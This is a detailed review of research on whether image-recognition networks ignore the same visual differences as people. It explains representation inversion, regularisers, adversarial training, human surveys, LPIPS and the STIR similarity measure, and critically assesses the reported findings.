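# Nanda, Gummadi, Weller and colleagues on whether neural networks ignore the same differences as people

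## How to find images that a network cannot tell apart

Each layer of an image-recognition network turns a picture into a list of numbers, called the picture's representation at that layer, and the network computes its answer from the last list. If two different pictures have the same representation at some layer, the network processes them identically from that layer onward, no matter how different they look to a person. Between 2021 and 2024, Vedant Nanda, Krishna Gummadi, Adrian Weller and several co-authors studied which pictures a network gives the same representation, and whether people also see those pictures as alike.

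Gummadi works at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems in Germany. Nanda was a doctoral student there and at the University of Maryland. John Dickerson, another regular co-author, also worked at Maryland. Weller is at the University of Cambridge and the Alan Turing Institute. Gummadi's European Research Council grant, "Foundations for Fair Social Computing", funded part of the research.

In the first paper, *Exploring Alignment of Representations with Human Perception* (November 2021), Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues proposed agreement with human perception as a sign of how far to trust a network's predictions. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues replaced the human judge with a second network in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022). Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues then largely rewrote the 2021 paper for the 2023 AAAI conference as *Do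 Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, in which they also tried to explain why earlier researchers had reached opposite conclusions on the same subject.

### Representation and invariance

Suppose a simple network receives two numbers and outputs only the first. It represents both (3, 5) and (3, 9) as 3. The network is invariant to changes in the second number, because they don't alter its representation. The 2022 paper calls inputs that share a representation "identically represented inputs", or IRIs. The IRIs of (3, 5) are all the pairs that begin with 3.

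Real networks also discard a great deal of information. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, studied a network that reduces a colour image of 227 by 227 pixels, or 154,587 numbers, to 4,096 numbers and finally to 1,000. Such a network cannot keep every image distinct, nor should it, since a photograph of a dog should get the same label in morning and evening light. But it matters which differences disappear, and Nanda's group usually measures this at the penultimate layer, the last one before the output. Two images with the same representation there must get the same label.

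Exact equality is hard to reach in practice, so Nanda and colleagues also count an image x′ as an IRI of x if the distance between the two representations, divided by the length of the representation of x, is at most a small number δ.

A network can respond to differences that people miss, or ignore differences that people notice. Suppose that a person notices a change to either number in a pair only if it is at least 1, and that the toy network now multiplies its output by 1,000. When (3, 5) becomes (3.1, 5), the person notices nothing, but the output rises from 3,000 to 3,100. When (3, 5) becomes (3, 9), the person notices the change, but the output stays at 3,000.

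Image networks make both errors. Adversarial examples exploit their over-sensitivity by altering a photograph too slightly for people to notice but enough to change the network's answer completely. Robustness tests mostly check for this error or for a loss of accuracy on unusual kinds of picture. Nanda's group looks for over-invariance, where the network ignores a change that people see. In their AAAI talk slides, Nanda, Kolling and colleagues (2023) called this "the other direction" of robustness evaluation.

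A network has to pass this test to agree with people, but the authors stress that passing is not enough. A network that copied every pixel to its output would have no IRIs apart from the image itself, so it would pass perfectly, yet it would react to every change that people cannot see.

### Standard and adversarial training

Standard training adjusts a network's weights θ to make its average error, or loss L, as small as possible over images x with correct labels y:

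minimise over θ the average of L(θ; x, y)

Adversarial training, which researchers developed as a defence against adversarial examples, adds a search inside this one:

minimise over θ the average of [the maximum of L(θ; x + δ, y) over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε]

For each training image, the procedure first looks for the small change δ that increases the loss the most. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered image. The limit ε on the size of δ keeps the change too small to matter to a person. Nanda's group measured this size as the square root of the summed squared pixel differences. They set ε to 1 for CIFAR10, a set of very small photographs in ten classes, and to 3 for the larger photographs of ImageNet.

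Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary images. In Nanda and colleagues' experiments, a standard ResNet18, a common 18-layer design, classified 94.94% of ordinary CIFAR10 test images correctly but none under attack. The adversarially trained version classified 80.77% of ordinary images correctly and 50.92% under attack.

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, argued that adversarial training does more than defend a network. If people ignore the permitted changes, training gives the network part of human perception. However, the formula directly addresses only over-sensitivity. Apart from the class labels, nothing in it requires the network to distinguish images that people distinguish. Any reduction in over-invariance is therefore a side effect that can only be established by experiment.

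### Representation inversion

To run such an experiment one needs IRIs, and two ordinary photographs almost never share a representation. Mahendran and Vedaldi's method, representation inversion, manufactures them. Training keeps the images fixed and adjusts the weights; inversion keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels. With g(x) for the representation of image x, it goes as follows:

1. Choose a target image xₜ, run it through the network and record g(xₜ).
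2. Choose a seed image x, normally random noise.
3. Compute the loss ‖g(xₜ) − g(x)‖ / ‖g(xₜ)‖ + λR(x). The fraction measures how far the two representations are apart. R is a regulariser, an extra term that favours some images over others, and λ sets its weight.
4. Work out, for every pixel, which way to change it to lower the loss, and move all pixels a small step in that direction.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the representations nearly match.

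Suppose we use the toy network in its original form, with target (3, 5), seed (8, 9) and no regulariser. Lowering the first number reduces the loss, so the search lowers it step by step from 8 to 3. Changing the second number doesn't affect the loss, so the search leaves it at 9 and ends at (3, 9). Whatever the network ignores stays as it was in the seed, so if the seed was noise, the result still contains noise.

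Dividing by ‖g(xₜ)‖ makes losses comparable between networks, but it can make a poor match look close. For example, two unrelated photographs might have the representations (100, 1) and (100, 3). The distance between them is only 2% of their length, so a search that stopped at 2% could accept one as a match for the other. Mahendran and Vedaldi noticed this problem and, when they reported errors, divided by the average distance between the representations of 100 test images. This shows whether a match is close compared with the usual distance between that network's representations of different images.

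### Three choices of regulariser

An image has countless IRIs, and the regulariser decides which of them the search will find. Nanda's group compares three choices.

With R = 0, the search only has to match the representation. The 2022 paper treats the result as an arbitrary draw from the set of IRIs, which is only roughly true because the search tends to stop at a matching image near its seed. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, describe how unregularised searches fill an image with fine, meaningless patterns. They trace these partly to layers that skip or pool pixels, which create checkerboard patterns in the gradient. So some of the noise in an unregularised result may come from the search as well as from the network's invariances.

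The "human-leaning" choice covers several techniques that make the result look more natural:

- A penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels, called total variation, smooths the image. In the toy case it would pull the second number towards the first and give (3, 3).
- Transformation robustness means randomly rotating, rescaling and recolouring the image a little before each step, so that the representation has to match under all these changes.
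- Steps in the Fourier domain treat the image as a sum of coarse and fine waves and adjust the strength of each wave, which discourages fine noise. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert were unsure whether this counts as a regulariser at all, because it changes the route of the search and leaves the best solutions where they were.

Nanda and colleagues tried all of these and based their reported human-leaning results on transformation robustness alone, because it gave the best-looking images. This choice biases the comparison towards agreement with people. It also narrows the search to a special kind of IRI, one whose representation changes little under small rotations. The bias is visible when the target is random noise, which the human-leaning search cannot reproduce because it suppresses the fine detail that makes up the noise.

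The adversarial regulariser, which the group introduced in the 2023 version, has the opposite effect. It sets R to minus the LPIPS distance between the image and the target. LPIPS, which Zhang and others published in 2018, estimates how different two images look to people. It feeds both images to a network already trained on ImageNet and compares the activations in the early layers. Subtracting this distance makes the search favour images that look unlike the target but keep its representation. This is the reverse of an adversarial example, which looks the same as the original image but changes the network's answer. The toy search would raise the second number from 9 to the largest value allowed.

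The same study later uses LPIPS in place of human judges. Images made to score badly on LPIPS will score badly in that evaluation, but people might judge some of them less harshly.

### The conflicting findings

An IRI is a metamer for a network. In perception research, a metamer is a stimulus that differs physically from another but that a given observer cannot tell apart from it. For example, two lamps with different mixtures of wavelengths can look the same yellow because the human eye has only three types of colour receptor.

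Feather, Durango and colleagues (2019), in *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems*, made metamers for image and audio networks. They started from noise and changed it until one layer of a network responded as it did to a natural image or a recording of speech, then asked people to recognise the result. People recognised metamers from early layers but not those from deep ones. Changing the audio networks to reduce distortion from pooling made their metamers easier to recognise, but people still could not recognise those from the deepest layers. Other networks also failed to recognise the metamers from roughly the same depth as people did, so the deep layers had invariances peculiar to each network.

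In the same year, Engstrom and colleagues inverted the penultimate layer of ResNet-50 networks without any regulariser. With standard training, the result still looked like the search's starting image, but with adversarial training it resembled the target, even when the target came from a class absent from the training data. When they forced the search to stay close to its starting image, it could still match the target's representation in the standard network. In the adversarially trained network, it could do so only after they loosened the limit far beyond the ε used in training, which makes it unlikely that the resemblance merely reflects local insensitivity to tiny changes. However, they showed the resemblance only through example pictures and did not survey human judges.

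Other work suggested that even ordinary networks keep content that people can recognise in their late layers. Mahendran and Vedaldi recovered recognisable parts of objects from the last layers of a standard network. Their reconstruction of a flamingo image showed several flamingos, or parts of them, at different positions and sizes. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert worked on a related but different task, finding images that excite a chosen neuron. They found neurons that responded to many kinds of balls, and one that responded to cats, foxes and cars.

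In the 2023 paper, Nanda and colleagues attribute these conflicts mainly to the loss function used to generate the images. The best evidence for this is in Mahendran and Vedaldi's paper. They gave the smoothing term a hundred times more weight in the deep layers than in the first ones, partly to get "visually meaningful" images. They reported that with a much weaker term, the inversions were still very accurate but barely resembled natural images. For the last layer of the same network, the average error was 5.3% at their weakest setting and 8.5% at their strongest, so the less natural images matched the network's representations better.

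The two visualisation papers discuss the choice of regulariser at length, so Nanda and colleagues are unfair to them in saying, on their slides, that the earlier authors did not engage with it. But the two papers' authors treated the regulariser as a way to get readable pictures, and did not ask how it affects conclusions about invariance.

The diagnosis explains only part of the dispute. Engstrom and colleagues used the same unregularised loss for both of their networks, but only the adversarially trained one gave images that resembled the target. Their standard network behaved much like Feather's, so the difference between their two networks comes from training. A larger study by Feather and others in 2023 supports this reading. Adversarial training brought the greatest improvement, though no network fully closed the gap with people, according to the summary in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances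 in Graph Neural Networks* (2025). *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) also found that late-layer metamers of single networks were unrecognisable. Images that had to match several networks at once could be recognisable, which suggests that the extra networks act partly as a regulariser by ruling out each network's peculiarities.

The regularisers also test different things. A human-leaning search that succeeds proves that at least one natural-looking image shares the target's representation, so the layer has kept some recognisable content. An adversarial search looks for an image that shares the representation but doesn't look like the target. Nanda and colleagues define agreement with people as a claim about every image with that representation, so a single counterexample disproves it, and the adversarial search is the stricter test. But almost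 every network fails that test, whatever its training, so it is useless for ranking them. Nanda and colleagues therefore keep it as a worst case and compare networks on images made without a regulariser.

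## Tests of whether people see the same images as alike

Inversion yields pairs of images that a network represents almost identically. Someone then has to judge whether the two images look alike. In 2019, Engstrom's group judged this themselves, while Feather's group asked people to name what they saw or heard. Naming only works for images that have names, and nobody can choose among ImageNet's 1,000 classes at a glance. Nanda and colleagues therefore asked people to compare images.

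### The alignment score and the surveys

Their alignment score is a simple share:

alignment = (generated images that look closer to the target than to the seed) / (all generated images)

Nanda and colleagues tested whether people see the same images as alike by running a two-choice survey on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. A worker sees a generated image with its target, usually a photograph, and its seed, which is random noise, and picks the one it resembles more. The score is the share of choices that go to the target. If the generated images still look like noise, workers pick the seed, so the score is close to 0%, not 50%.

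A separate matching survey leaves out the seed. The worker sees three targets and matches each generated image to one of them, so random guesses are right about 33% of the time. Three random ImageNet photographs usually differ so much that the matching is easy, so the group added a hard version with three photographs that people in an earlier study had rated as similar.

Each survey contained 100 images, and three workers completed it for $7.50 each. All workers passed the attention checks. The generated images came from inversion without a regulariser. The table shows the results for adversarially trained networks, in per cent, next to the scores obtained by using LPIPS in place of human judgments.

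| Training images | Network | People, two-choice | LPIPS, two-choice | People, matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | ResNet18 | 96.0 | 87.3 | 97.5 |
| CIFAR10 | DenseNet121 | 98.7 | 91.8 | 97.6 |
| CIFAR10 | InceptionV3 | 82.0 | 54.1 | 84.5 |
| CIFAR10 | VGG16 | 38.8 | 4.0 | 55.4 |
| ImageNet | ResNet18 | 93.2 | 53.4 | 96.0 |
| ImageNet | ResNet50 | 99.5 | 53.6 | 99.5 |
| ImageNet | VGG16 | 95.5 | 59.4 | 91.8 |

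With standard training, three of the four CIFAR10 networks scored 0.17% in the two-choice survey and DenseNet121 scored 9.8%. The three ImageNet networks scored between 0% and 5.3%. In the matching survey, standard networks scored between 33% and 42%, so people were matching their images almost at random. Three workers are too few to rank networks whose scores differ by a few points, but the gap between the two kinds of training is far too large to come from the choice of workers.

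The two-choice survey is a weak test, however. By the group's definition, a network agrees with people if people see the generated image and the target as the same. Survey participants only judge whether the image looks more like a photograph than like static, so a blurred patch in the colours of a dog would pass. The hard matching task is stricter, because a blurred patch would fit several similar photographs. The adversarially trained ImageNet networks still scored between 88% and 97% on it.

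Nanda and colleagues also repeated the two-choice survey with targets that, like the seeds, were random noise. This made the test stricter, although they ran it for a different reason. In one version, the target and the seed were two samples of the same kind of noise, so people could tell which one the generated image resembled only if it closely matched in detail. The score of the adversarially trained CIFAR10 ResNet18 fell from 96% to 31%, and that of the ImageNet ResNet50 fell from 99.5% to 71%. The group attributed the drop to the difficulty of the task for people. It could also mean that the networks keep less detail of images unlike those in their training, and the survey cannot separate the two explanations.

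### LPIPS in place of people

Surveys are too expensive to repeat for dozens of networks, so the group used LPIPS for the rest of the study. They counted the generated image as closer to the target or the seed, whichever had the smaller LPIPS distance from it. They averaged the results of four versions of LPIPS, built on either AlexNet or VGG16, with or without extra training on human judgements.

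Nanda and colleagues call LPIPS a reliable proxy because it orders the networks much as people do. The table supports this where the differences are large. LPIPS separates networks with standard training from adversarially trained ones, and it puts the four CIFAR10 networks in the same order as people do. It is much less reliable for measuring how well a network agrees with people. For the adversarially trained ImageNet networks, LPIPS puts agreement at 53% to 59%, while people's judgments put it at 93% to 99.5%. The results from the four versions of LPIPS also have a standard deviation of about 20 points.

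The scores also vary between experiments. The adversarially trained CIFAR10 ResNet18 scores 87% in the comparison with people, 63% in the comparison of regularisers and 76.5% in the test of data augmentation. InceptionV3 scores 54%, 23% and 24%. New training runs or different samples of photographs may be the cause. A difference of less than about 30 points between two networks is weak evidence if it is measured with LPIPS alone.

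Later work points to similar limits. *Structured Uncertainty Similarity Score (SUSS)* (2025) notes that measures such as LPIPS track human perception better than pixel-by-pixel measures, but also react to changes that people cannot see. This might explain why LPIPS gives poor scores to images that people accept. *CLPIPS* (2026) cites a finding that existing measures agree only moderately with people's rankings of AI-generated images.

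### How the regulariser changes the result

To show that the loss function affects measured alignment, Nanda and colleagues inverted the same networks with each of their three regularisers and scored the images with LPIPS. The table shows some of the alignment scores as percentages.

| Network | Training | No regulariser | Human-leaning | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 ResNet18 | adversarial | 63.25 | 79.00 | 0.33 |
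| CIFAR10 VGG16 | adversarial | 0.25 | 41.41 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR10 ResNet18 | standard | 0.00 | 21.09 | 1.33 |
| ImageNet ResNet50 | adversarial | 51.00 | 45.75 | 14.00 |
| ImageNet ResNet50 | standard | 0.00 | 16.25 | 0.00 |

The two adversarially trained CIFAR10 networks differ in accuracy by at most one point on ordinary images and three points under attack, so they would look equivalent in accuracy tests. Without a regulariser, however, their alignment scores are 63 points apart. The human-leaning regulariser narrows the gap to 38 points, and the adversarial one removes it. The survey confirms that the networks really differ, since people gave them 96% and 39%.

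The group concludes that the human-leaning regulariser overestimates agreement with people. This is clear on CIFAR10 and for two of the three standard ImageNet networks. But for the adversarially trained ImageNet networks, the regulariser changes the score by about five points at most, and it lowers the score for ResNet50.

The claim that nearly every network has invariances that people do not share is based on the adversarial column. But the search worked against LPIPS, which was also the only measure used to judge the results. The example pictures from an adversarially trained ResNet50 look nothing like their targets, so the claim is plausible, but a two-choice survey on these images would test it much better.

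### What training changes

The group next varied one part of training at a time, again using LPIPS to score images made without a regulariser. Adversarial training had by far the largest effect. Two variants, TRADES and MART, which weigh the loss on ordinary images against the loss on altered ones, also gave much higher scores than standard training.

Data augmentation means flipping, rotating or recolouring the training images at random. The ResNet18 adversarially trained on CIFAR10 scored 76.5% with augmentation and 30% without it. The authors call augmentation crucial for some networks, but this difference is the only large effect in their results. DenseNet121 scored about 94% either way. On CIFAR100, a similar set of small images with 100 classes, ResNet18 scored 82.5% with augmentation and 81.5% without. Standard networks stayed at 0% to 1% even with stronger augmentation.

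SimCLR is a way to train a network without labels. The network learns to give similar representations to two altered versions of one image and different representations to different images. The group also trained an adversarial version. For each training image x, it adds an altered image x′, chosen within a small limit ε so that its representation lies as far as possible from that of x:

maximise over x′ the distance ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖, with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε

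On CIFAR10, this version reached the highest alignment in the early and middle stages of training, above the best adversarially trained network with labels. Leaving out recolouring made little difference to alignment, although SimCLR needs it for good accuracy. So changes to images that help a network classify don't always improve its alignment with people.

In their summary, the authors list residual connections, adversarial augmentation and a SimCLR-type loss as ingredients of good alignment. Residual connections are shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output. ResNets have them and VGG16 does not, which fits the CIFAR10 results. However, they report in their appendix that architecture hardly matters on CIFAR100 and ImageNet, and people in the ImageNet survey gave VGG16 a slightly higher score than ResNet18. The evidence for residual connections is therefore limited to the pattern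 on CIFAR10, which could also reflect the many other differences between the architectures.

The appendix also limits the claim about adversarial training. Because ordinary adversarial training on ImageNet takes a lot of compute, the group tested augmentation there with a less demanding method, which restricts the change to each pixel separately (an l-infinity limit) instead of the total change to the image. ResNet50 then scored 0% with and without augmentation. ResNet18 scored 0.75% without augmentation and 13% with it, but the 13% comes entirely from one of the four versions of LPIPS. The standard deviation across the versions is 22.52, which is only possible if one version counted 52 of the 100 images as closer to the target and the other three counted none.

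These networks failed despite adversarial training, so the type of limit or the use of a training method that needs less compute may matter a great deal. But people never saw these networks' images either, and the survey showed that LPIPS scores ImageNet networks too low.

### Asking people to name the image

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues used the naming task again with many more networks. They started from 400 ImageNet photographs in 16 everyday categories, such as dog, chair and airplane. Participants saw a photograph or a metamer for 0.3 seconds, then a noise pattern, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. They named roughly 89% of the unaltered photographs correctly, compared with about 6% expected from random clicking. About 20 people took part in each of 12 image experiments, 270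 in all.

They chose naming because a same-or-different question would be too strict. A person can see that two photographs of a dog differ in lighting, but a network built to recognise dogs may rightly ignore the difference. They also checked that inversion had worked. A metamer had to match its target much better on three measures than random pairs of training images match each other, and the network had to assign the metamer and target to the same class. These checks guard against the false matches that can arise from dividing the error by the length of the representation.

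For all ten standard networks, including five trained on larger datasets, people's performance fell close to chance at the last layers. People did no better at the last layers of four networks trained without labels, including SimCLR. This suggests that the adversarial part of the SimCLR experiment by Nanda and colleagues produced most of the effect.

Adversarial training made metamers easier to recognise in every network tested, including some trained with an l-infinity limit. Training with random changes of the same size did not help, so exposure to noisy images cannot explain the benefit. For every network, people still failed to recognise some late-layer metamers. The near-perfect scores in the two-choice survey are therefore partly due to the task being easy, since an image can look more like a photograph than like noise without clearly showing what it depicts.

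Feather and colleagues also tested whether a regulariser helps people recognise metamers. Adding Mahendran and Vedaldi's smoothing terms made the metamers of a standard AlexNet easier to recognise, but less so than adversarial training did. So with human judges too, the loss function affects the result less than training does.

The reason adversarial training works is less clear. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, those that resisted attacks better did not have significantly more recognisable metamers (correlation 0.31, p = 0.099). Two modified versions of AlexNet were equally robust, yet people recognised the metamers of one much more often. Feather and colleagues suggest that adversarial training removes invariances peculiar to a single network. Consistent with this, they found that the metamers people could recognise were largely those that other networks could recognise too.

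### Networks as judges

This last result has encouraged researchers to replace human judges with other networks. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025), other networks recognised 99% of the late-layer metamers of an adversarially trained ResNet50, but only 12% to 31% of those of a standard one. With the study's own gradient-free search method, the figures were 72% to 89% for the adversarially trained network and 64% to 78% for the standard one. The size of the gap between the two thus depends on how one searches for invariances.

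*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* also used about 25 networks as judges. The study included vision transformers, which relate all parts of an image to one another, whereas convolutional networks such as ResNets scan it with small filters. Images made to match several ordinary transformers at once looked unnatural, and other networks failed to recognise them. Images made from adversarially trained transformers looked natural, but other networks still often misclassified them.

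The study concludes that convolutional networks have more human-like invariances. The transformer result does not support this well because, as the authors note, networks can misclassify images that people identify easily. People need to judge the natural-looking images that networks fail to recognise.

### Starting from human perception

All these tests look for over-invariance. In *MAME*, Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026, first posted in 2025) worked in the opposite direction. They changed a photograph to alter a chosen feature in an adversarially trained ResNet50. Participants saw the original and the changed image in turn, then one of them again, and said which it was. The program made the change smaller after two correct answers and larger after a mistake, until it found the change that people could only just detect.

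The eight participants overlooked larger changes when the feature came from the network's first layer than when it came from a middle or late layer. Every such change alters the network's representation, so the first layer is more sensitive to these changes than people are. Early layers keep almost everything in the image, so they pass metamer tests despite this fault. The experiment covered only texture-like features of one network, and participants saw the images away from the centre of their gaze, where vision is less sharp.

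### Newer networks

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested four newer ImageNet networks, two of them transformers, all adversarially trained with an l-infinity limit. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of the networks confidently disagreed, for example one that one network classified as a lion and another as a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each picture. The study did not compare representations.

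Each network agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of the pictures made to target it, while the majority view of the other participants predicted a person's choice 85% to 87% of the time. The low figures are partly a result of the design. Whenever two networks give opposite answers, a person must agree with exactly one of them, so the four networks must average 50%. The finding is that none of the four stood out. A network that categorised as people do would have scored about 86%, and the other three would have averaged below 50%.

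Seventeen other adversarially trained networks, which were not used to make the pictures, give a fairer estimate. They agreed with people on 61% to 73% of the pictures, and the more robust ones did no better than the rest. On average, one of these networks agreed with an individual participant 67% of the time, while two participants agreed with each other 81% of the time. Reznik and colleagues point out that adversarial training controls a network's answers only very close to natural images, and their pictures lay outside that range. Most images that inversion produces from noise also lie outside it.

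## Measuring whether two networks share invariances

Human surveys, LPIPS and most robustness tests use human vision as the standard. These robustness tests count a change to an image as irrelevant because people would ignore it. In their 2022 paper, Nanda and colleagues argue that robustness is always relative to some observer, and that a second network can serve as that observer instead of a person. The test then measures whether one network ignores the changes that the other ignores.

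A network is a convenient observer because researchers can read its representation directly. Nanda and colleagues point out in their talk slides that human perception is known only through approximations such as class labels. The group also suggests that a regulator could use such comparisons to check whether an updated network still ignores what the old version ignored, and that makers of driverless cars could check whether two systems perceive the road alike.

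### How STIR works

The group's measure, Similarity Through Inverted Representations (STIR), involves a reference network m₁, which supplies the invariances, and a tested network m₂:

1. Take a sample X of ordinary images.
2. For each image, start from random noise and use inversion without a regulariser to find an IRI for m₁. Together, these IRIs form the set X′.
3. Run both X and X′ through m₂.
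4. Use CKA to measure how similar m₂(X) and m₂(X′) are.
5. Repeat with new samples and average the scores.

In symbols, STIR(m₂ | m₁) is the average of CKA(m₂(X), m₂(X′)). The network after the bar is the reference.

CKA, or centered kernel alignment, scores from 0 to 1 how similarly two sets of representations arrange the same images. Kornblith and others proposed it for networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). Write Y for m₂(X) and Z for m₂(X′), with one row per image and one column per neuron, and subtract each column's average. Linear CKA, the version in STIR, is then

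CKA(Y, Z) = ‖ZᵀY‖² / (‖YᵀY‖ · ‖ZᵀZ‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A more intuitive calculation gives the same number. For every two images in Y, multiply their representations number by number, add up the results and enter the sum in a table. Do the same for Z. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, each read as one long list of numbers.

One network can share another's invariances without the reverse being true. Let m₁ output only the first number of a pair, and let m₂ output both. m₁ gives the same output for (3, 5) and (3, 9), but m₂ does not, so m₂ does not share m₁'s invariance. If the two numbers vary equally and independently, and the search leaves a random second number in each pair, the formula gives STIR(m₂ | m₁) = 0.5. For m₂, the only IRI of each pair is the pair itself, so m₁ also represents the two identically and STIR(m₁ |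 m₂) = 1.

### Why ordinary images are not enough

Researchers normally run the same ordinary images X through two networks and use CKA to compare m₁(X) with m₂(X). Nanda and colleagues give three reasons why this cannot reveal shared invariances.

Their most important argument is that an invariance is a claim about an intervention, that the representation would stay the same if someone changed the input in a certain way. They cite a central result of causal theory, which is that observations alone cannot establish the effect of an intervention. Suppose that in every pair in a dataset, the second number is twice the first. A network that outputs only the first number and a network that outputs only the second have a CKA of 1, although each ignores changes to the number the other outputs. The difference appears only when someone breaks the pattern, for example by changing (3, 6) to (3, 9).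 Photographs contain many such patterns. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) gives the example of dog ears and dog fur, which usually appear together.

Ordinary CKA is also symmetric, so it gives one score, but measuring shared invariance requires two, one for each direction. Finally, its designers meant it for comparing two networks, which may use different neurons for the same purpose, so it scores the best match between them. A test of invariance compares two outputs of a single network, which should be equal. This argument also counts against STIR, which applies CKA to the outputs of a single network.

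### Networks that differ only in their random start

In the main experiment, the group trained ResNet18s on CIFAR10 from different random starting weights. They computed the scores at the penultimate layer from 1,000 training images and averaged them over five runs. The last column shows how often the two networks assigned an IRI to the same class. Where both networks had the same kind of training, the table gives both directions.

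| Reference | Tested | CKA | STIR | Worst-case STIR | Same class (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard | standard | 0.967 | 0.605, 0.562 | 0.085, 0.064 | 52.1, 34.7 |
| adversarial | adversarial | 0.937 | 0.934, 0.939 | 0.096, 0.078 | 89.1, 90.1 |
| standard | adversarial | 0.536 | 0.405 | 0.054 | 14.0 |
| adversarial | standard | 0.536 | 0.509 | 0.070 | 55.5 |

(The paper's running text appears to swap the labels of the mixed pair. The table above follows its definition of STIR.)

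On ordinary images, the two standard networks are nearly identical by CKA, but they share far fewer invariances than the adversarially trained pair. Their STIR of about 0.6 is still high given that people in the surveys almost never saw the target in the IRIs of a standard ResNet18. A second standard network puts 35% to 52% of such images in the same class as the first, compared with about 10% by chance, so the two networks share some invariances that people lack.

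The group checked STIR against how often the two networks' predictions agreed. This check supports the large differences in the table but not the smaller ones. In one direction, the standard pair has a higher STIR than the mixed pair with an adversarially trained reference (0.562 against 0.509), but its networks agree much less often (35% against 56%).

Another check is less convincing than the authors suggest. For each image, they searched for a change that kept the reference network's representation the same but altered the tested network's, and measured the size of that change. They expected networks with more shared invariances to need larger changes. The average was about 8.6 for the standard pair and 16 to 17 for the adversarially trained pair, as they predicted. But the mixed pair with a standard reference, which has the lowest STIR of all, needed the largest change, 19.3. With the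 roles reversed, the figure was 7.4. The size of the change seems to depend on whether the tested network is adversarially trained, which makes its representation hard to alter at all.

For the worst-case version of STIR, the search also tries to make the tested network respond differently. It minimises

‖m₁(x′) − m₁(x)‖ − ‖m₂(x′) − m₂(x)‖

The scores fell below 0.1 for every pair, including the two adversarially trained networks. Like the adversarial regulariser in the comparison with people, this version is too strict to rank networks, so the group used ordinary STIR for the other experiments. The worst-case loss can also fall while the match in m₁ gets worse, provided that m₂'s representation changes even more, so a low score is meaningful only if the images are still IRIs of the reference.

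### Robustness, depth and training

Nanda and colleagues tested whether STIR reflects degrees of robustness by adding a network with weaker adversarial training, which searches for the most harmful change in one step instead of ten. Under attack, the ten-step network classified 51.5% of images correctly, the one-step network 34.6%, and the standard network 0%. The table shows STIR for each combination.

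| Reference | Tested: ten-step | Tested: one-step | Tested: standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ten-step | – | 0.93 | 0.51 |
| one-step | 0.86 | – | 0.52 |
| standard | 0.41 | 0.34 | – |

In each pairing, the score is higher when the more robust network is the reference. Nanda and colleagues say this is true by construction, because a more robust network has "superior" invariances. But most IRIs lie outside the range of small changes that adversarial training covers, so the result does not follow from the training method. A simpler explanation is that the IRIs of adversarially trained networks usually resemble their targets, as people judged in the surveys, so other networks are likely to recognise them too.

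Two networks trained in the standard way from different random starts share more invariances in their early layers than in their late ones. With adversarial training, their STIR scores are almost equally high in all layers. The group found both patterns for ResNets and VGG networks. Early layers also score higher than late ones when one network is trained on CIFAR10 and the other on CIFAR100. According to the slides, the final layers of such a pair have a STIR of almost zero after standard training, which the group attributes to features specific to each dataset.

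The group compared four architectures, ResNet18, ResNet34, VGG16 and VGG19, at the penultimate layer. ResNets shared many invariances with one another under either kind of training. After adversarial training, networks of different architectures also had high scores. In the slides, the group reports higher scores whenever a ResNet is the reference. They suggest that residual connections carry the widely shared invariances of early layers through to the end of the network, but did not test this, for example by removing the connections.

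The group trained a ResNet18 on 5,000 images, then on 10,000, and so on up to 45,000, to imitate a product that its makers keep updating. STIR between successive versions rose and then levelled off. The group concludes that adding data has diminishing returns for shared invariance. However, the first update doubles the data and the last adds only an eighth, so one would expect later versions to resemble each other more anyway.

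The group also compared ordinary adversarial training with TRADES and MART. ResNet18s trained with the three methods had similar accuracy on ordinary images and under attack, but their STIR scores were only around 0.5, compared with 0.94 for two networks with the same adversarial training. The group concludes that the methods achieve robustness in very different ways, which is too broad, since a figure caption in the same paper makes an exception for TRADES and ordinary adversarial training. The scores were also much higher for VGG16, although MART and ordinary adversarial training still differed. Networks can therefore be similarly robust without sharing invariances, but how much two methods differ depends on the architecture.

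### Other studies with inverted images

Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022), in *If You've Trained One You've Trained Them All*, reached similar conclusions with a related method. They also inverted images through one network, but then compared both networks' responses to the inverted images, whereas STIR compares one network's responses to the original and inverted images. The blog post *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity* gives an average similarity between architectures of 0.67 on ordinary ImageNet photographs and describes the similarity on inverted ones as quite low. More robust networks were more alike, whatever their architecture. Jones and colleagues took this as a sign that robust networks tend towards a universal set of representations.

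Klabunde and colleagues tested this idea on three datasets, with CKA and three other measures. On inverted images, more robust networks were more alike on every dataset and by every measure, so the effect of adversarial training is not an artefact of CKA. But on ordinary images, the networks' predictions agreed less often as robustness increased. They traced much of the disagreement to the final classification layer. Replacing that layer in robust ImageNet networks with a newly trained one made the predictions agree more often. Two networks can share many invariances and still give different answers, which matters if a regulator wants to use STIR to approve an update.

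In *What Happens During Finetuning of Vision Transformers*, Merlin, Nanda and colleagues (2023) applied STIR to networks before and after fine-tuning (further training on a new task). They defined forgetting in a layer as 1 − STIR(new | old), and learning as 1 − STIR(old | new). A vision transformer trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned to classify CIFAR10 barely changed in its early layers according to CKA, but STIR showed both forgetting and learning there.

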